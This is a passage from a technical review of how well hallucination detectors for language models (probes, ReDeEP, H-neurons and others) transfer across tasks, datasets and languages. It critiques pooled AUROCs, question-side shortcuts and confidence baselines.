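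$$H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\alpha \sum_{l} P_{t,l} - \beta \sum_{h} E_{t,h}\right)$$

Here $P_{t,l}$ is memory use at block $l$, $E_{t,h}$ is source use at head $h$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. The sums cover only the blocks and heads most strongly associated with hallucination.

Sun and colleagues report ReDeEP's AUROC only for RAGTruth as a whole. With Llama-2-7B it is 0.733, or 0.746 for a version that scores longer chunks of text. Dubanowska and colleagues compared this with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. The rule's AUROC is 0.712, and its output correlates slightly better with the human labels than ReDeEP's scores do. With Llama-2-13B, the rule's AUROC is 0.809 and ReDeEP's is 0.818.

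The rule's score of 0.712 follows from the base rates. The precision figures imply that 82% of business descriptions, 35% of answers and 34% of summaries in the Llama-2-7B test data are hallucinated. The rule therefore flags 54% of the hallucinated outputs and 12% of the sound ones, which gives a score of (1 + 0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71.

When Dubanowska and colleagues scored ReDeEP on each task separately, every score was well below the pooled one:

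| Model | Business descriptions | Questions | News summaries | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

Each task has only about 150 test answers per model, so for Llama-2-7B, random guessing would usually score between 0.40 and 0.60 on the questions and between 0.38 and 0.62 on the business descriptions, where few answers are sound. ReDeEP's 0.636 on questions is probably a real but weak signal, and its 0.395 on business descriptions could be due to chance.

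The task can be identified from the model's hidden states. A linear probe on the last token's hidden state in the final layer perfectly identified the business descriptions, the only task with prompts in JSON, a format that lists fields and their values. Any detector trained on the pooled data can therefore lower its error by using the task, though this doesn't prove that a given detector does so. Pooling the tasks also weakens some of the evidence for ReDeEP's mechanism. Sun and colleagues found that 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads made more use of the source in sound answers than in hallucinated ones, but they pooled the tasks too, so the result may partly reflect a difference between describing a business and summarising an article.

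Pooling the tasks explains only part of detectors' performance on RAGTruth. With Llama-2-7B, Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probes scored 0.64 to 0.69 on the separate tasks, compared with 0.795 on the pooled tasks, and *SIRIN*'s probes did considerably better within each task.

### Transfer between tasks and to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on the others. These are the scores of a linear probe on Llama-2-7B:

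| Training task | Tested on questions | Tested on business descriptions | Tested on news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.572 | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Business descriptions | 0.560 | 0.556 | 0.446 |
| News summaries | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.601 |

The probe scores close to chance on other tasks, but the drop is only 0.06 because it hardly works on the task it was trained on either. One reason may be that the researchers used the layer with the best pooled score, which could favour a layer that separates the tasks well. SAPLMA was even weaker on its training task, averaging 0.56 there and 0.55 on other tasks. With Llama-3-8B, one type of classifier transferred somewhat, scoring 0.634 on questions after training on business descriptions and 0.615 after training on summaries.

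The test on SQuAD is more informative, because detectors trained on SQuAD work there. The models answered questions about short passages, much as in RAGTruth's question task, and a larger model judged the answers against SQuAD's references. With Llama-2-7B, three kinds of classifier trained on SQuAD scored 0.66 to 0.69 on it. The same kinds of classifier scored 0.48 to 0.51 on SQuAD when Dubanowska and colleagues trained them on all of RAGTruth, and 0.45 to 0.54 when trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth. ReDeEP scored 0.516 on SQuAD even with settings chosen for SQuAD, so poor transfer does not explain its low score.

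ReDeEP needs no conventional training, but someone has to choose its heads, blocks and weights. On Dolly, a smaller set of tasks with source texts, its AUROC for Llama-3-8B was 0.622 when the settings were chosen on Dolly and 0.501 when they were chosen on RAGTruth.

The near-chance scores may understate how much transfers. An AUROC should use the full ranking of a detector's scores, but many of these figures appear to come from yes-or-no verdicts. One classifier, for example, flagged every answer on most of the unfamiliar tasks and scored exactly 0.5. A detector can flag every answer because its cut-off is wrong for the new task, even if it still ranks hallucinated answers above sound ones. It would be useless until the cut-off was adjusted, but this would not mean that the tasks lack a common signal.

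Dubanowska and colleagues recommend that researchers define hallucination rigorously, compare detectors with naive rules and simple linear probes, and train or tune on one dataset and test on another. They also want detectors to be consistent with logical relations such as negation and to mark which part of an answer is wrong. They suggest studying narrower problems, such as whether a model recognises the name in a question, instead of seeking one detector for everything. But they accept that a future method might generalise where these detectors failed.

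Besides making a useless detector look good, pooling results across subjects can hide a useful signal. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B right and wrong numerical answers to read. One score, based on how widely the hidden states of an answer's tokens spread out, reached an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on historical dates and 0.53 on counting words, but only 0.57 on all three together. Typical scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. The researchers then compared each answer's score with the scores it received when its number was changed slightly. This raised the pooled AUROC for small errors from 0.56 to 0.96. The correction relies on numerical answers supplied to the model.

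### Predicting errors from the question alone

Within a single task, a detector can also predict the label from the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) studies probes that predict, before a model answers a closed-book question, whether its answer will be correct. The paper describes several features of questions that such a probe could use.

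If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe can predict its errors by recognising history questions, and will then wrongly flag the historical facts that the model does know. A probe can also predict errors from the type of question. In Mintaka, a set of questions on eight subjects, Llama-3-8B got 73% of yes/no questions right but only 40% of those with numerical answers. Incomplete answer keys have a similar effect. ParaRel, a collection of simple facts, gives "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong although Bernoulli worked in both. A probe can then learn that answers about fields of work are usually labelled hallucinations.

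Nobody can list every such feature, so Seo and colleagues estimate their combined effect. They treat the hidden state $s$ as containing information about the question, $s_Q$, and about the model, $s_M$, and assume that their contributions to a probe's score add up:

$$A(s_Q, s_M) \approx A(s_Q) + A(s_M)$$

To estimate $A(s_Q)$, Seo and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B will answer a question correctly, using the output of sBERT, a separate text model with 22.7 million parameters, for that question. sBERT can represent a question's topic and form, but it should encode few of the answers and has no access to Llama's hidden states. They call the classifier's score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). If the probe scores higher than the AQE, they attribute the difference to Llama.

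The AQE was between 0.67 and 0.83 on all six datasets, so a predictor with no access to the model can get an AUROC of about 0.7. They then made four of the datasets harder to predict from the question. For ParaRel and Explain (which asks for a description of a person or thing), they tested on domains absent from the training data. For HotpotQA they removed questions that compare two options, and for Mintaka they changed both domains and question types.

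| Dataset | AQE, original | Probe, original | AQE, changed | Probe, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.686 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.554 | 0.732 |

The probe's score fell on every dataset, by as much as 0.185 on ParaRel. Output confidence held up better when Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word, which makes the first token's probability more informative. It scored 0.731 on ParaRel's new domains, slightly more than the probe, but only 0.623 on Explain. A single confidence value can hold little information about a question's topic, which may be why it depends less on familiar domains.

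### Why the two contributions do not add up

The additive assumption can't be right for raw AUROCs. If both sources were uninformative, each would score 0.5 and the sum would be 1.0, but the true combined score would be 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from every score first fixes this case but not the general one, because the combined score can't exceed 1.0, which leaves the second source less room to improve it.

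Suppose instead that the two signals are independent and each follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If $z$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability equal to the AUROC, then the best combination of the signals satisfies

$$z^2 = z_Q^2 + z_M^2$$

If the question's signal and the model's signal each score 0.80 alone and 0.88 together, subtracting the question's score from the combined score leaves only 0.08 for the model, even though the two signals are equally good alone.

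On ParaRel, the probe's advantage over the AQE rose from 0.06 on the original data to 0.13 on new domains. Seo and colleagues interpret such increases as greater use of information about the model. Under the independence assumption, however, the same figures imply that the score from the model's signal alone would fall from 0.78 to 0.69. The real signals are probably not independent, so these are not better estimates, but they do show that we can't tell from the size of the gap how much a probe relies on the model.

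The increase isn't consistent across datasets either. On Explain, the gap falls from 0.15 to 0.07. For the original Mintaka and HotpotQA data, the paper appears to subtract HaluEval's figures by mistake. With each dataset's own AQE, the gap barely changes on Mintaka, from 0.10 to 0.11, but still grows on HotpotQA, from 0.10 to 0.18. The AQE is most useful as a baseline, and it is high enough to cast doubt on many reported scores.

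### Difficulty as a shortcut or as self-knowledge

A probe that flags hard questions may be relying on a shortcut, or it may be detecting a legitimate signal about the model's own knowledge. A question's difficulty depends partly on which model answers it. If a name was rare in a model's training data, the model may represent it as unfamiliar, which would be a good reason to doubt its answer. Other models trained on similar text would also represent the name as unfamiliar, and sBERT might encode it as obscure. An outside predictor's success therefore doesn't prove that the probe uses only the question's topic or wording.

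Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model can predict its own errors better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict each other's success and their own on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from the questions alone. Neither was noticeably better at predicting itself. However, the accuracies they highlight, 77.6% and 78.2%, are weak evidence, because Llama gets about 78% of the exam right and always predicting that it will succeed would do as well.

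In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's success from its own hidden states or from another model's, with both models reading only the question. On complete test sets, a model's own states usually predicted its success no better than the other model's did. But both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so signs that one would fail also predicted failure by the other. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

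On these questions, a model's own states predicted its factual errors better than other models' states did, but not its errors in mathematics. The advantage was small. In a follow-up that added a larger model, it was 0.015 to 0.034 for the three smaller models when averaged over layers, and at most 0.081 at the best layer. The layer-averaged figures also imply that the rival probes scored about 0.48 to 0.56, so even a model's own states were not much better than chance. Most of what these probes detect before an answer can therefore also be detected from other models' states, and only a small part is specific to the model and to factual recall.

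Difficulty shared between models is still useful for deciding which answers to check. It is not a sign of ungrounded generation, though, because it is the same for every answer to a question, including a correct one that the model recalled and a wrong one that it made up. It can also make transfer worse. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, removed from the answer's hidden state $h_A$ the part that lies along the question's hidden state $h_Q$:

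$$v = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\, h_Q$$

They trained one probe on $v$ alone and another on $v$ together with the question's hidden state. Adding the hidden state improved the score for all four models on familiar datasets, but lowered it for all four by 0.01 to 0.10 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that neither probe had seen. The probe trained on $v$ alone scored 0.72 to 0.78 on BioASQ. Some of that score may still come from the question's difficulty, because removing one direction can't remove everything about the question.

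### Separating the answer from its task and question

Researchers can avoid most of the pooling problem by reporting a separate AUROC for each task, with its base rate and number of test items. They should also choose layers and settings by the average of those scores, because choosing by the pooled score favours detectors that recognise the task.

Anyone who needs a pooled figure can sample the outputs so that every task has the same base rate. In the example at the start of this section, they could keep all 140 sound outputs from task A and 140 of the hallucinated ones, and 460 of each from task B. A detector that only identifies the task would then score 0.5. If the training data is balanced in the same way, recognising the task no longer helps the detector during training. Matching base rates doesn't solve the problem that Yeats and colleagues found, where typical detector scores differ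 between tasks for other reasons, so a separate result for each task is still necessary.

For questions, the equivalent baseline is a predictor that sees only the question, trained on the same labels and data split as the detector. sBERT is a convenient choice, but a stronger text model gives a harder test. All the answers to a question should also go into the same part of the split. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, point out that the released code for one recent detector puts answers to the same question in both the training and test sets, which can inflate the detector's score.

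Sharma and colleagues also propose a measure that removes the question's influence. They sample ten answers to each question and compare hallucinated answers only with correct answers to the same question. A detector that has learned only the question's difficulty gives all ten answers the same score, so it gets 0.5 on this measure. But the measure leaves out every question that the model always gets wrong, including those where it knows nothing about the subject and invents an answer each time.

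*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows why both kinds of comparison are useful. It probes the hidden states of models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, after 48 tokens and in cases where the model has not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, while a classifier using the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens scored 0.641. Across questions, the probe did no better than a fine-tuned language model reading the same text. When two answers to the same question were compared, however, the hidden states still carried a signal about correctness.

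## Testing transfer between datasets

A detector may pass these checks on one dataset and still rely on something peculiar to that dataset. To test for this, researchers keep the model fixed, train the detector on one dataset and score it on another. They need two more scores on the second dataset to interpret the result. One comes from a detector of the same kind trained on that dataset, and shows how well such a detector can do there. The other comes from a measure that needs no training, usually the model's confidence in its own output, and shows how well researchers can detect hallucinations without a probe.

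Suppose a detector trained on the new dataset scores 0.85 there, a detector transferred from another dataset scores 0.76, and the language model's confidence scores 0.75. The detector trained on the new dataset is 0.35 above chance (0.5) and 0.10 above confidence. The transferred detector is 0.26 above chance, about three-quarters of that detector's margin, but only 0.01 above confidence, a tenth of its margin.

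### Early tests with source texts

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-13b write news summaries, conversational replies based on a supplied fact, and restaurant descriptions based on a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each output. The researchers then trained probes on the model's hidden states to predict whether a response contained any hallucination.

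They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated responses that the probe flags. F1 depends heavily on the base rate. If a share $p$ of responses is hallucinated, a detector that flags everything scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Hallucinations appeared in 28% of the summaries, 70% of the replies and 54% of the descriptions. These rates are the minimums for judging the scores below. The confidence measure is the average log-probability of the response's tokens.

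| Tested on | Flagging everything | Confidence | Probe trained on the other two tasks | Probe trained on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Conversation replies | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes transfer poorly. This is clearly true of the replies and descriptions, where a transferred probe is hardly better than flagging everything. On summaries, a transferred probe's score drops by only 0.02, but confidence alone achieves most of that score.

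Some of the failures, such as those in Dubanowska and colleagues' tests, may come from the cut-off used to label text as hallucinated. A probe trained only on summaries had an F1 score of 0.06 on restaurant descriptions, so it must have missed nearly all the hallucinations, but F1 doesn't measure how well it ranked them against accurate text.

The same study tested whether probes trained on artificial errors could detect natural ones. For summaries, the artificial errors came from an existing set of edited summaries. For the other two tasks, the researchers changed the source so that it no longer supported an existing response. Probes trained on these errors scored 0.66, 0.83 and 0.71 on the model's natural errors in the three tasks, compared with 0.75, 0.94 and 0.90 for probes trained on natural errors.

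The reverse direction worked much better for two of the tasks. Probes trained on natural errors scored 0.90 on artificial errors in replies and 0.94 on those in descriptions, where flagging everything would score 0.67. On summaries they scored 0.17, which may partly reflect different annotation rules. One possible reason for the better transfer is that artificial errors have several telltale features, only some of which natural errors share. A probe trained on artificial errors can learn features that natural errors lack, but one trained on natural errors has to learn the shared ones.

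CH-Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the probes' failure to transfer between tasks. Each probe may have fitted confounding features of its own task or dataset, in which case training on a larger mixture of tasks might isolate a consistent signal. Alternatively, there may be no consistent signal across tasks.

### Subtracting confidence

Orgad and colleagues ran a much larger test, with ten datasets and four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote their own answers to factual questions, arithmetic problems, common-sense puzzles and film reviews that they had to classify as positive or negative. For each target dataset, the procedure had four steps:

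1. Find the layer and token at which a probe trained on the target dataset works best.
2. Train a probe at that layer and token on each of the other datasets, and score it on the target. If the AUROC is below 0.5, replace it with one minus the AUROC.
3. Score a confidence measure on the target, namely the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer.
4. Subtract the confidence score from each transfer score.

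For a probe trained on dataset $a$ and tested on dataset $b$, the result is

$$\Delta_{ab} = \max(A_{ab},\ 1 - A_{ab}) - C_b$$

where $A_{ab}$ is the transfer AUROC and $C_b$ is the confidence score, which depends only on the target. Because few of these differences were above zero, Orgad and colleagues infer that earlier evidence for a universal truthfulness signal may have been overstated.

How much the subtraction removes varies greatly by dataset. These are the scores for Mistral-7b-instruct:

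| Target dataset | Confidence | Probe trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Movies (who played a given role) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Math (arithmetic problems) | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Natural Questions, with passages | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| HotpotQA, with documents | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| NLI (does one sentence imply another) | 0.54 | 0.93 |
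| Winobias (pronouns and gender stereotypes) | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Winogrande (pronouns and common sense) | 0.48 | 0.84 |

On the three sets of closed-book factual questions, the confidence measure scores within 0.10 of a probe trained on the target dataset. Even a probe that transferred perfectly could improve on it very little, so a small difference is weak evidence against a shared signal. On the last three datasets, the confidence measure is nearly useless, which leaves a probe a lot of room to do better. Orgad and colleagues found transfer among the closed-book factual sets and also among the last three datasets, where they attribute it to a shared skill of common-sense reasoning.

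The common-sense result is the more interesting of the two because confidence explains less of it, but it has other possible explanations. On Winobias, a probe that reads only the question scores 0.82, perhaps because models tend to err when the right answer goes against a stereotype. Confidence would also have explained more of the result if it had been measured by the lowest logit in the whole response instead of in the exact answer. That measure scores 0.61 on Winogrande and 0.62 on NLI.

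Two features of the procedure favour the probes. Reversing scores below 0.5 counts a probe as successful when its predictions are backwards, although a user without labels for the new dataset wouldn't know to reverse them. Choosing the layer and token also uses the new dataset's labels. Even with these advantages, the probes rarely beat confidence, which makes the negative result more convincing. Transfer between TriviaQA and the arithmetic problems works in only one direction, which remains unexplained.

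### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether more varied training data would help probes transfer between datasets. They first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, using Llama-2-7b-chat. The better probe classified 82.3% of TruthfulQA's answers correctly but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% accuracy on those eight datasets.

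They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task. The eight test datasets came from three other kinds of task, and the probes saw no examples of these in training. One probe used logistic regression and the other used the difference between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect answers. Averaged by task, their accuracies were:

| Held-out task | Logistic regression | Difference of averages | Asking the model | Probability of the answer |
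|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions (3 datasets) | 70.7% | 71.0% | 69.5% | 64.9% |
| Summarisation (2 datasets) | 72.3% | 73.6% | 66.5% | 57.0% |
| Sentence completion (3 datasets) | 65.7% | 67.9% | 58.9% | 59.6% |

The probes averaged 69.2% and 70.5%, about 15 to 20 points more than the same kinds of probe trained only on TruthfulQA. The variety of training datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. But on closed-book questions the probes were only one or two points better than asking the model, and most of their advantage came from the other two tasks. Adding the test datasets' own training examples raised the logistic probe to 79.1%, so a good deal of what it could learn was specific to each dataset.

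The probes' advantage over asking the model also depends on how well the model judges answers. With Mistral-7b, a base model that judged answers badly, the best probe averaged 77.1% and the best baseline 64.3%. With Llama-2-13b-chat, the figures were 73.9% and 72.7%.

Liu and colleagues see these results as support for a universal boundary between true and false answers in the hidden states. However, the tested model didn't write the answers. Some wrong answers were the incorrect options from multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 wrote many of the others. A probe could have learned to recognise GPT-4's false answers on the training datasets and used the same shortcut on TriviaQA, where GPT-4 also wrote the wrong answers. The baselines don't include a simple text classifier that would reveal this. The shortcut is less likely to explain the sentence-completion results, where the wrong answers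 were the datasets' own options.

### From templates to a model's own answers

SAPLMA, the 2023 probe that *PARALLAX* also tested, was originally trained on simple statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. The false statements were made by random substitution, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced SAPLMA's results and then made the test progressively more realistic.

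They first replaced the random falsehoods with ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the truth. Each probe was still tested on a subject absent from its training data. For Llama-2-7b, the best layer's accuracy had been about 0.83 on the original statements. On the new ones, it was 0.74 for a probe trained on the original statements and 0.77 for one trained on the new statements. Plausible falsehoods were therefore harder to detect, and training on them helped only slightly.

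They also repeated a test on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, an older open model, and labelled by human judges. A probe trained on the original statements reached an AUROC of 0.77 on these sentences, compared with 0.61 for a classifier based on BERT, a separate text model. The probe's accuracy was only 0.64 at the usual cut-off of 0.5, but rose to 0.73 with a new cut-off, which averaged 0.89. Much of the probe's ability to rank the sentences had transferred, even though its original cut-off no longer worked well.

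The hardest test used answers to TriviaQA questions. Llama-2-7b and OPT-6.7b answered each question ten times, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers. For each model, Servedio and colleagues kept only the questions it got right about half the time. They trained probes on questions from 13 quiz websites and tested them on questions from a fourteenth. Average accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.60 for both models at every layer, and choosing a better cut-off didn't help.

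The low scores probably come from the choice of questions. When a model gets every question right about half the time, recognising hard questions doesn't help a probe, though much of what probes detect elsewhere is question difficulty. Switching between templates and natural text can't explain the scores, because these probes were trained on the same kind of answers they were tested on.

But Orgad and colleagues found a usable signal in similar cases. They had Mistral-7b-instruct answer each question 30 times and used a probe to choose one answer. On TriviaQA, this greatly increased accuracy where the model gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often. Their probe read the last token of the exact answer, while Servedio and colleagues' probe read the last token of the statement. This could explain part of the disagreement, though the models also differed. The near-chance accuracy therefore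 gives reason to doubt one common kind of probe but doesn't rule out a signal elsewhere in the answer.

### Semantic entropy and changes between layers

One way to make a detector less dependent on a dataset's answer key is to train it to predict semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of uncertainty. They group sampled answers that mean the same thing, estimate the probability $p_c$ of each group and calculate

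$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Semantic entropy is 0 if every answer means the same thing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, and if each counts as a third of the probability, the entropy is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Calculating this for every new answer is slow because the model has to generate several others. A semantic entropy probe instead learns to predict the entropy from the hidden states of a single answer.

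In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how well these probes, SAPLMA and a new detector of their own transfer between datasets. At each layer, the new detector compares how strongly the current token attends to each earlier token with how far the change in its hidden state from the previous layer points towards that token. A close match suggests that attention is driving the change, and a poor match suggests that the feed-forward block contributes more to it. The detector averages each layer's match score over the answer's tokens and feeds the averages to a small classifier.

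These numbers follow a similar pattern across layers on all four datasets tested (HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA), and Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to expect transfer. However, transfer depends on a stable difference between hallucinated and sound answers, which a stable average doesn't guarantee. The ICR Probe scored at least 0.66 on every unseen dataset. Its average score was 8.61% lower on unseen datasets than on the one it was trained on, compared with drops of 10.18% for SAPLMA and 11.67% for semantic entropy probes.

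Semantic entropy probes therefore lost the most performance, although they had seemed likely to transfer well. This comparison comes from researchers proposing a competing method and covers only four datasets, so it doesn't establish how well the probes transfer in general. The probes were also fairly weak on the datasets they were trained on. For two of the three models, their average score there was lower than that of an untrained measure based on the probabilities of several sampled answers.

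Zhang and colleagues don't report the transferred probe's advantage over confidence measures, but their other results allow a rough estimate. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the ICR Probe has an average AUROC of 0.82 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.76 for Llama-3-8B. If each fell by the reported average, the transferred scores would be about 0.75, 0.71 and 0.70, or slightly lower if the reported percentages are AUROC points rather than relative drops. Taking the better of two untrained confidence measures on each dataset gives averages of 0.72, 0.69 and 0.67. The transferred probe's advantage would therefore be at most about 0.03.

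### Changing the language and the questions

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, separated a change of language from a change of questions. They used TruthfulQA in English, the same questions translated into Arabic, and HalluScore, a different set of questions in Arabic. Six models wrote answers and GPT-4o labelled them. The detector used changes in hidden states and attention between layers, together with the probabilities of the output tokens. These are the AUROCs averaged over the six models:

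| Training set | Tested on TruthfulQA, English | Tested on TruthfulQA, Arabic | Tested on HalluScore, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore, Arabic | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Changing the language reduced the detectors' performance more than changing the questions. Detectors lost about 0.03 on average when transferred between the two Arabic sets, but about 0.13 between the English and Arabic versions of the same questions. The cross-language loss was larger even though Alansari and colleagues rescaled the test set's features separately in those tests to make the two languages comparable.

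Transfer varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. A detector for Phi-4-mini trained on English scored 0.78 on Arabic, the same as one trained on Arabic. For SILMA-9B, an Arabic-optimised model, detectors trained on one language and tested on the other scored 0.43 and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Whether a detector transfers between languages may therefore depend on how the model represents them.

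The HalluScore results are also less precise than they look, because the models hallucinated on almost all of its questions. The F1 scores imply that only nine of Phi-4-mini's 206 test answers were free of hallucinations. With so few such answers, random guessing would usually score between about 0.31 and 0.69. For this model, training on Arabic TruthfulQA instead of HalluScore raised the score on HalluScore from 0.57 to 0.72, but much of that increase could be due to chance.

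The detector's inputs include token probabilities, so some of what transferred could be ordinary confidence. But when Alansari and colleagues trained the detector on each group of features separately, the hidden-state features usually transferred best and the probability features were the least consistent. This is some evidence that a signal beyond the probabilities transfers, although hidden states also contain information about confidence.

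### How much confidence already provides

In these studies, detectors trained on one question-answering dataset and tested on another typically score between about 0.6 and 0.75. The model's confidence often scores in the same range without any training. Detectors most clearly outperform confidence on tasks where confidence works badly, such as common-sense puzzles and summaries in which someone else has inserted errors.

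Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet benchmark uses the same prompts, labelling and scoring for all its detectors on tasks that include multiple-choice questions, summarisation, code generation and software tool use. The usefulness of a model's self-reported confidence varies strongly between these tasks, so confidence is not a fixed standard for comparison either. A transferred probe's score may therefore reflect how hard the new task is for every detector. Researchers need to measure confidence again on each target dataset and try more than one version of the measure.

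Subtracting one score from the other also doesn't show whether the probe and confidence detect the same errors. If both score 0.70, the difference is zero either way, but combining them would raise the score to about 0.77 if the two signals were independent and normally distributed. Researchers could check by fitting one predictor to confidence alone and another to confidence and the probe's output together, both on the original dataset, and comparing them on the new one. If the second predictor did better, that would show that the probe had carried over information that confidence lacks, even if the probe on its own never beat confidence.

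## Testing transfer at the level of single neurons

Most of the detectors described so far read whole hidden states. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucination, and that these "H-neurons" predict it across very different kinds of question. Later studies have repeated the experiment with other tasks and models, and their results seem to conflict.

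### How to find an H-neuron

The neurons are in the feed-forward blocks. For each token, a block computes one number per neuron, the neuron's activation $z_j$, and multiplies it by that neuron's output vector $w_j$. The block's output $h$ is the sum of these products. Gao and colleagues measure a neuron's contribution at token $t$ by its share of the output's length:

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\, w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

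CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced the ratio in *ReLU² Wins* to measure how much a block's output changes when its weakest neurons are left out. Gao and colleagues apply it to one neuron at a time.

For training data, a model answered TriviaQA questions ten times each. The researchers kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, and GPT-4o marked the words that stated each answer. They averaged every neuron's CETT over those words, and separately over the rest of the response. A logistic regression then learned to separate the answer words of hallucinated responses from everything else, by minimising

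$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

where $\theta_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$. The second term, called an L1 penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The H-neurons are those left with a positive weight, which means that they contribute more when the answer is false.

Keeping only the consistent cases gives clean labels, but it also maximizes the difference in difficulty between the two groups, so neurons that respond to unfamiliar questions could be mistaken for H-neurons.

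### Transfer, over-compliance and base models

In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, H-neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about nine out of 459,000. Gao and colleagues tested each classifier without retraining on Natural Questions, BioASQ and NonExist, a set of questions about invented things such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Half the responses in each test set were hallucinated, so guessing gives 50%. These are the accuracies across the six models:

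| Test set | H-neurons, average | H-neurons, range | Equally many random neurons, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.8% | 70.1–83.6% | 62.4% |
| Natural Questions | 68.8% | 63.3–71.5% | 57.2% |
| BioASQ | 71.4% | 66.0–75.5% | 58.3% |
| NonExist | 80.9% | 43.1–96.7% | 62.3% |

The classifiers clearly transfer, but all four sets consist of closed-book questions. The model's confidence also predicts errors fairly well on such questions, and Gao and colleagues don't compare it with the classifiers. The NonExist results are the hardest to interpret. No answer to these questions can be right, so the sound responses are presumably refusals, and the classifier may only be distinguishing answers from refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did worse than guessing on this set.

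Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 as the models generated text. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopt false information from the prompt, abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, and follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that H-neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the request at the expense of truth or safety.

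If so, H-neurons may contribute to hallucination without being a sign of ungrounded generation. When a model repeats false information from its prompt, the prompt supports the claim. In a summarisation task, the same tendency could make the model more faithful to its source.

Gao and colleagues report results for random neurons in the detection tests but not in the scaling tests. They also don't report whether suppressing H-neurons reduces ordinary factual errors. Two later studies checked this, and neither found that it did. When Vaddi and Vaddi set H-neurons to zero in three models, the hallucination rate changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found that suppressing the H-neurons of Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons in the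 same layers lowered it to 48.2%.

The last part of the original study concerns where H-neurons come from. Classifiers trained on instruction-tuned models also worked on the corresponding base models, with AUROCs above chance for all six models on three datasets. Instruction tuning also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. The signal therefore seems to arise in pre-training. However, this tests transfer between two stages of a model's training, using the same kinds of question at both.

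### Six domains that are also different tasks

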